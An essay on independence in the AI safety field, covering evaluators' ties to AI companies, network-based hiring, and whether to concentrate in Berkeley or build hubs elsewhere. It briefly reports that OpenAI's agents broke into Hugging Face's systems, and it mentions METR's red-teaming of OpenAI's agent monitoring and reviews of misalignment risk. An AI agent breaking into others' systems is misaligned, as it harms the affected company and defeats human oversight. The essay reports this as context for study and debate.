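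In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) accepted in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models pursuing unintended goals was low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities. They called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Two days later, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reported several weaknesses in how OpenAI watched its own AI agents. Rein, of METR, and Kaufman, of Redwood, had spent three weeks with deep access to OpenAI's systems. According to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026), OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR hadn't checked this.

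So close ties haven't stopped METR from publishing embarrassing findings about either company. This counts against the simplest version of the charge, that evaluators who know and like the people they examine will overlook their faults, but it doesn't rule out a milder bias. METR has agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was low. It did so again in November in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), though it found it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The agreement may well be correct. To find out whether the ties matter, someone would have to give the same evidence to evaluators without such ties.

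The companies' control over publication may be a bigger problem than friendship. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's review. But the next month, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers who can't see the evidence have to trust the evaluator, so even the appearance of a conflict of interest becomes damaging.

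Evaluators have asked for better terms. In September 2026, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls for editorial control, strict limits on redaction, no payment that depends on the findings, and funding that would continue after an unflattering report. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team and said evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. These terms are an improvement, but the company still decides which evaluators to let in.

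### Whether AI wealth would reduce the dependence

Berger defends philanthropy by arguing that someone has to pay for outside scrutiny now, because governments move too slowly and companies shouldn't regulate themselves. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Redwood might not have been able to employ a chief scientist without philanthropy.

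Much more money may be coming. Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees hold about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Giving away 10% of that each year would provide $37 billion across all causes. Berger says this depends on OpenAI and Anthropic listing their shares. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

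This would make the field less dependent on Coefficient Giving but tie more of its budget to the companies that evaluators examine. The OpenAI Foundation already presents this problem, because its wealth is largely a stake in OpenAI. Without the foundation, Coefficient Giving's expected share for 2026 would be 65% instead of 56%, so more than half of the apparent diversification comes from one AI company's shares. TNW adds that a fall in those shares could cut the budget for scrutiny just when it was most needed.

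Donors could weaken the link by selling shares early and giving the cash to trustees with no stake in AI. Evaluators would then have less reason to care about a company's share price, though it is less clear whether they would feel free to criticise their donors' life's work.

### How people get jobs

Two people trying to move into AI safety published two interview studies in 2026 on hiring for non-research jobs such as operations and management. The first drew on eight accounts from the employers' side, mostly from organisations working on policy or on building the field. Four accounts named personal connections as the most common route to a job, and three others implied it. Some organisations had tried open recruitment but received few applications, or found few candidates who knew the field well enough.

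The follow-up added 25 interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter AI safety and seven with organisation leaders and talent specialists. One organisation had received 670 applications for a single post. One candidate for a job managing a small team went through eight stages over eight months, including two work tests that took eight hours in total, several interviews and a work trial. Five people on the hiring side described questions about a candidate's values that really tested familiarity with the community, such as which events the person had attended and whether they knew the vocabulary.

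People who screen this way can mistake unfamiliarity for lack of commitment and miss useful experience. In a reply to the research, a public health worker with more than 20 years in the profession said several people had described former government employees as too rigid for AI safety. The worker pointed out that people in public health often face new problems with too little information.

One of the 25 interviewees had kept criticism of employers private because an employer might serve as a reference and was in close contact with other organisations where the interviewee might apply. This is the clearest case in these studies of dependence leading to silence. The samples are small, and most of the job-seekers in the follow-up came forward after reading the earlier article, so the follow-up probably attracted people with frustrating stories. Neither study is specific to Berkeley.

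Research hiring also relies on personal knowledge of candidates. In late 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that the most persuasive evidence about a candidate was having worked with them or a strong recommendation from a trusted colleague, ahead of credentials, interviews and publications. MATS has an interest in this finding, because it sells itself to donors partly as a way to provide such evidence, and its funders include Coefficient Giving. But the finding matches what employers say elsewhere.

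### Why employers prefer people they know

Employers have good reasons to prefer people they know. Alex Altair, who was recruiting for Dovetail, a small research team, told Transformer that it was "just so much easier" to hire someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. At five minutes each, reading 670 applications takes about 56 hours, which is a lot for a small organisation. AI has also made applications less informative. One recruiter in the follow-up study spoke to applicants who couldn't discuss the experience listed on their résumés.

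As MATS Research explains, hiring the wrong junior researcher may also waste much of an organisation's training capacity, because senior researchers can supervise only a few juniors well. A colleague's frank opinion is therefore very useful, more so than references from professors, who tend to call all their students brilliant.

These arguments justify giving weight to a trusted recommendation, but not looking only among friends of friends, because an employer can't learn from a referral how good the people outside the network are. An organisation that always hires through its network may be satisfied with its hires and never learn whom it missed. One employer in the interviews hired a senior professional with no AI safety experience, who picked up the necessary background within weeks and made the organisation much more efficient.

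Open fellowships give people without connections a way to become known in the field. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that research fellowships will produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice the number of people who worked full-time in the field in 2025. But many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and few train people for operations or management. They therefore help some talented young researchers enter the network, but a 45-year-old who can run a finance department may still need to know someone in it.

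Work tests are probably a better route for that person. The employers in the initial interviews disagreed about how much commitment to the cause should count, but most relied on practical tests for operations jobs. At one organisation, several candidates with impressive résumés did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obviously suitable background did very well.

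## Staying together in Berkeley or building hubs elsewhere

Employers who hire people they know will often hire people who live nearby, which gives anyone who wants a job in AI safety a reason to move to Berkeley. Defenders of the hub think the move is worthwhile because people work better when colleagues, funders and the AI companies are close. Critics want more hubs in other cities, partly for people who can't move and partly in the hope that people in a new hub would think differently.

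### What people gain by working near each other

Economists use the term "agglomeration benefits" for the productivity gains that come from people in one field working near each other. Some of the best evidence comes from *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (Moretti, 2021), which followed 109,846 inventors and found that those who moved to a city with a large cluster in their field then produced more and better patents. The ten largest clusters hold 69% of US inventors in computer science and 77% in semiconductors.

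The gain from a bigger cluster is fairly small for each person. In a 2019 working-paper version of the study, Moretti estimated that an inventor's output rises in proportion to the size of the cluster raised to the power 0.066, so doubling a cluster would raise each member's output by about 5%. These gains add up across a country. Moretti calculated that spreading inventors evenly over American cities would cut the number of patents by about 11%.

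The working paper also found a larger effect in Rochester, New York. When Kodak declined, the city's high-tech cluster shrank by about half, and inventors there who worked for other firms outside photography became about 21% less productive relative to inventors in other cities. Losing a main employer also hurts a city in other ways, so the smaller cluster may not explain the whole drop.

If safety research behaved like patenting, splitting the Berkeley scene into two equal hubs would reduce each researcher's output by somewhere between 5% and 20%. Defenders of staying together are right that this would be a real loss, but a field might reasonably accept it in exchange for better judgement. Moretti measured output, not whether a field's beliefs are true. Researchers who share a mistaken premise could write more papers by working in the same place without correcting the mistake.

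Defenders also point to projects that began with a chance friendship. In *location discussion takeaways*, mingyuan (2020) reports that Oliver Habryka thought he very likely wouldn't have started the new version of LessWrong if he hadn't known one of his collaborators socially. A commenter who had worked on the revival agreed that living in the same city made it much easier, but had laid the groundwork while living in Austin and flying in for reunions, so regular visits may provide part of the benefit.

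Proximity to the AI companies is harder to replicate elsewhere. Berkeley is a train ride from the headquarters of OpenAI and Anthropic, which helps groups such as METR and Redwood, whose evaluations depend on the companies giving them access. Evaluators based elsewhere could fly in for a three-week investigation, but they couldn't have lunch with company staff every week. Those lunches also produce friendships that make critics doubt the evaluators' independence.

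### Why nobody leaves first

Many people in Berkeley complain about the rent, the wildfires and the homelessness, but stay because everyone else is there. Berkeley is a Schelling point, a place people choose because they expect others to choose it.

A simple model shows how strong the pull can be. Suppose a person gains *c* from having all their colleagues in the same city, and proportionally less from having only some of them there. A rival city is cheaper or pleasanter, which is worth an extra *a*. If a share *s* of the colleagues already live in the rival city, moving there pays when *a* + *cs* is greater than *c*(1 − *s*), which means

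*s* > 1/2 − *a*/(2*c*)

If a rival city's advantage over Berkeley is worth a fifth as much as having every colleague nearby, 40% of colleagues must move there before the next person gains by following. This is true even if moving costs nothing and everyone would be happier if they all moved.

A commenter on a later proposal guessed that a joint move by the main organisations would take weeks or months of each one's time. In 2020 the pandemic made moving unusually easy, because people were working remotely and many of Berkeley's shared houses had emptied, so mingyuan invited LessWrong readers to propose somewhere better. They suggested many places, including Austin, Oxford and Prague, but didn't agree on one.

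mingyuan, who worked for MIRI but was writing personally, then recommended staying. Before the pandemic the Bay Area had at least 400 rationalists, by mingyuan's estimate, but when mingyuan and some housemates went through everyone they knew, they could think of only five who might follow MIRI to rural New Hampshire. This was a guess by one household. It is more persuasive because mingyuan disliked living in the Bay and would have moved everyone to Oxford if a magic wand could do it.

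The commenter who had worked on LessWrong from Austin was less worried. They thought the Boston and Seattle groups might have been healthier if Berkeley hadn't drawn people away from them, and that the Bay Area community seemed to have mostly survived the pandemic's quarantines and temporary departures. They also thought that concentration helps a community get work done, while dispersion helps it recruit. That seems right, so the best arrangement depends on whether a field has a greater need for new people or for coordination among its existing members.

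### MIRI's search for a new home

MIRI came closer to leaving Berkeley than most organizations there. In late 2020 it was considering rural New Hampshire and the area around Toronto. By the time it asked LessWrong readers for advice in 2021, it had spent hundreds of hours narrowing its options to 30 parts of the United States.

MIRI, which had about 18 researchers and ten or so other staff, most wanted a place where its researchers could think unusually clearly. It was looking for a quiet campus of at least 20 acres, close to nature but within driving distance of a city. It also wanted the surrounding area to be safe, affordable and tolerant, a place where partners could find work and friends might move too.

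MIRI found two suitable properties. One was near Bellingham, Washington, a town of 90,000 between Seattle and Vancouver, and the other was near Peekskill, New York, a little over an hour by train from Manhattan. MIRI also liked Austin, Reno and southern New Hampshire but had found no campus there. An Open Philanthropy employee, speaking personally, warned that both properties were too far from a big city to attract good staff, especially people whose partners also needed jobs.

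That June, MIRI decided to stay. The main reason it gave was that it had become less sure of its strategy. It didn't want to pay for a move based on a guess about what it would look like in two to five years. It had also grown more worried about isolation and dark winters in Bellingham and about Lyme disease around Peekskill. It planned to rely less on its Berkeley office and expected some staff to live elsewhere. A commenter on the EA Forum later gave a different explanation, saying MIRI had stayed because the established community was too important to leave.

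The LessWrong post about the "Berkeley Bubble" treats this search as evidence that MIRI wanted "comfort, not coverage" of different kinds of people. According to its writer, MIRI ended up choosing between Berkeley and a smaller place like it, and almost nobody in the 160 comments asked whom a location would exclude.

The original thread supports only part of this. MIRI asked how local culture would affect its thinking and wanted "intellectual exchange with people in the area". It praised New York as more like ten cities with ten cultures side by side. A contact had told MIRI that New Hampshire and Austin would probably be the best American locations for its researchers' thinking, and the post's author mostly agreed. The critic's summary of the final choice omits Peekskill. The critic also recommends looking near Boston, although the parts of New Hampshire closest to Boston were among MIRI's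 five favourites.

But the critic is right about whom MIRI wanted to meet. MIRI asked many questions about ticks but none about living near judges, legislators or civil servants. Its criteria, which it said few places met, included "aren't extremely conservative". It cared much more about how neighbours would affect its researchers' thinking than about whom those researchers might one day need to persuade. A secluded campus might also have made the social closure worse, since staff would have met even fewer outsiders than in Berkeley.

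### The case for the East Coast

A 2022 post on the EA Forum argued that effective altruism's American centre should be the corridor from Boston to Washington. The post covered the whole movement, and said that existing organisations in the Bay, especially those working on AI safety, might be best off staying there. But it suggested that people starting new organisations, programmes and events consider the East Coast first.

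Its main reason was recruitment, because the corridor has far more top universities than the Bay Area. The corridor also has centres for other causes: biosecurity in Boston and Baltimore, government policy in Washington, and animal welfare in New York. Travel would be easier, because a flight from Boston to New York takes an hour and a half, while one to San Francisco takes nearly six hours. The writer also expected lower living costs in Boston and Washington, and hoped that distance from Silicon Valley would make the movement look less like a project of Silicon Valley billionaires.

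Commenters disputed many of these reasons, arguing that recruiters can live near universities without everyone else joining them, and that if low costs were decisive, people should move to the countryside. One commenter thought it was "slightly like cheating" to count three distant cities as one hub, because people in a hub should be able to meet every week. Another called the argument for keeping the main hub in the Bay "totally ironclad" for anyone who thinks AI is the greatest risk. That argument is convincing for people who need frequent contact with the companies, but much less so for someone drafting legislation.

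A Washington resident agreed with the conclusion but thought most of the post was rationalisation. The resident's own reason was that the Bay is a bubble whose members lose touch with the world's actual problems. Someone else asked whether the same wasn't true of every rich city, and the resident replied, without offering evidence, that it was worse in the Bay than anywhere else.

One reply came from a commenter in Boston who liked the city's flatter social order. This commenter saw a status pyramid in the Bay, with a clear divide between people who had access to the best shared offices and those who didn't. But they suspected that Boston was more relaxed only because it was less of a hub, and expected a pyramid to form there too if it grew as busy as Berkeley. If that is right, people who want a flat social order may have to keep their hubs small and give up some of the benefits of size.

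### Two plans for more hubs

More recent proposals would keep Berkeley as a hub and add others elsewhere. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* defines a hub as a shared office that helps the field grow in its city. Each hub would house new organisations, independent researchers and remote workers, and give local groups somewhere to meet. The essay suggests opening hubs in cities with many technology workers and no such office, including Seattle, Denver, Atlanta and Montreal.

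Its best argument concerns people in mid-career. An engineer with a mortgage and children at school often can't move to Berkeley the way a recent graduate can, however worried they are about AI. The model of moving costs hardly applies to this engineer, who is choosing between a small local group and none. The field also needs mid-career people, since few of its fellowships train anyone for operations or management.

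The essay also argues that too much concentration leads to groupthink. As evidence, it says, without giving examples, that the British and Bay Area movements already have distinct identities and priorities, and that the resulting debate improves both.

The essay lists four objections to its own proposal. The people able to set up a good hub have other valuable things to do. A city needs safety researchers to justify a hub, but it can't attract them without one. Offices are expensive, though according to the essay money is not the field's main constraint. And a new hub could do net harm by drawing people away from the Bay, Washington or London. This last objection is serious for a 23-year-old who would otherwise have moved to Berkeley, but weak for the engineer, who would not have moved there anyway.

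The founder of the Lisbon AI Safety Hub has a more active plan to send experienced founders to cities without a hub. Each visiting founder would stay for three to six months, work from a shared playbook, and help a paid local leader start an organisation. They would then move on and keep advising from a distance, and could start three or four hubs a year. Candidate cities include Seoul, Kyiv and Jakarta. Africa has only seven AI safety communities, fewer than the Netherlands.

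The plan has some precedent. An outsider started the Singapore AI Safety Hub with a local contact. The Lisbon founder, also an outsider, found plenty of people who were already interested and had nowhere to go. A sceptical commenter replied that a hub depends on local knowledge and networks, and that existing support groups could give advice without sending anyone. The plan partly addresses this by making a local person the owner from the start, but a good local leader may be harder to find than a willing visitor. The Lisbon founder also admits that talented locals may leave for London or San Francisco.

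### London, Washington and newer hubs in late 2026

London is the strongest alternative to the Bay Area. The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a nonprofit that provides offices and support to safety organisations, has agreed to take 82,000 square feet in King's Cross, about a third more space than Constellation has in Berkeley, according to La Vie Zine's *AI Safety Nonprofit Takes 82K SF At BlackRock's King's Cross Campus* (2026). LISA says it has outgrown its current offices and expects to move in 2027.

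OpenAI has also agreed to take 89,000 square feet in the same part of London, and Anthropic has leased 158,000 nearby. Google DeepMind was already in the city. Safety researchers in London will therefore have some of the access to AI companies that defenders of Berkeley value, and will probably form similar friendships with their staff.

London also has a large employer that doesn't depend on philanthropy, the taxpayer-funded AI Security Institute, which is part of the UK's science and technology department. Its recent work includes large experiments on how chatbots persuade people and comparisons of the hacking abilities of open and closed models. These subjects also interest people in Berkeley, but a government has its own reasons to study them.

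State funding doesn't solve the problem of access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) consider the institute highly effective but point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to make companies share their models, so, like METR, it relies on their goodwill. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help.

Washington's hub works mainly on policy. Its organisations try to inform or persuade legislators and officials, so they have to talk to people from both parties, which Berkeley's researchers can avoid. Some of their money comes from the same source as Berkeley's. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology started in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, which also supported the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a group that places technology specialists in Congress and federal agencies.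 The MATS contractor's unfamiliarity with Americans for Responsible Innovation suggests that Washington can still be remote from the rest of the field.

The newer hubs are much smaller. The Lisbon hub is preparing its first fellowship, using ready-made course material that other new hubs could also adopt. Like most young hubs, it is prioritizing recruitment, so it doesn't yet have a research agenda to compare with Berkeley's.

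### Whether a new hub would think differently

Building a hub in another city doesn't guarantee new opinions. If people in Lisbon learn AI safety from the same courses as people in Berkeley, they may be almost as likely to share a Berkeley researcher's mistakes as someone else in Berkeley would be, in which case asking for their views as well would add little.

The Lisbon founder's plan shows how this could happen. Each hub would follow the same playbook and could adapt the same courses. One measure of success is that at least five people from each city go on to other fellowships or to jobs in AI safety. The founder lists as one of the main risks that a hub "drifts in value alignment" after losing contact with the core of the field. A critic of groupthink might see some of that drift as the reason to have another hub.

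The founder's worry is reasonable because a hub that stopped caring about catastrophic risk would no longer be doing AI safety. But a funder could require a hub to work on that risk without telling it which arguments to believe. The plan doesn't identify a source of funding. Coefficient Giving is expected to supply more than half the field's money in 2026, so many new hubs would probably apply to it, and some would wonder which views it favored.

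The best evidence that a different institution can produce different thinking comes from London, where the AI Security Institute produced the critique comparing research on AI scheming to the failed attempts to teach language to apes. Its lead author, Christopher Summerfield, is a cognitive neuroscientist at Oxford who had a career outside AI safety, and the comparison drew on the history of psychology. His training probably mattered at least as much as where he was based. The institute has also hired people with more typical AI safety backgrounds, such as Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming its chief scientist.

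A hub for people in mid-career could also make it easier to disagree with funders. An engineer who joins one in Denver keeps old friends, a house and a good chance of returning to an ordinary job. Telling a funder that its favourite research programme is a mistake is therefore much less risky for the engineer than for a 23-year-old who has moved to Berkeley on a fellowship and lives with colleagues. The two may hold the same opinions at first, but the engineer would find it easier to say so if those opinions changed.

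Donors who want new ideas as well as more staff should consider whom a hub recruits and how much freedom it has. They could give some of their money to local people with established careers in other fields, let them choose their own questions within AI safety, and promise not to judge the hub by how many of its members move to Berkeley.
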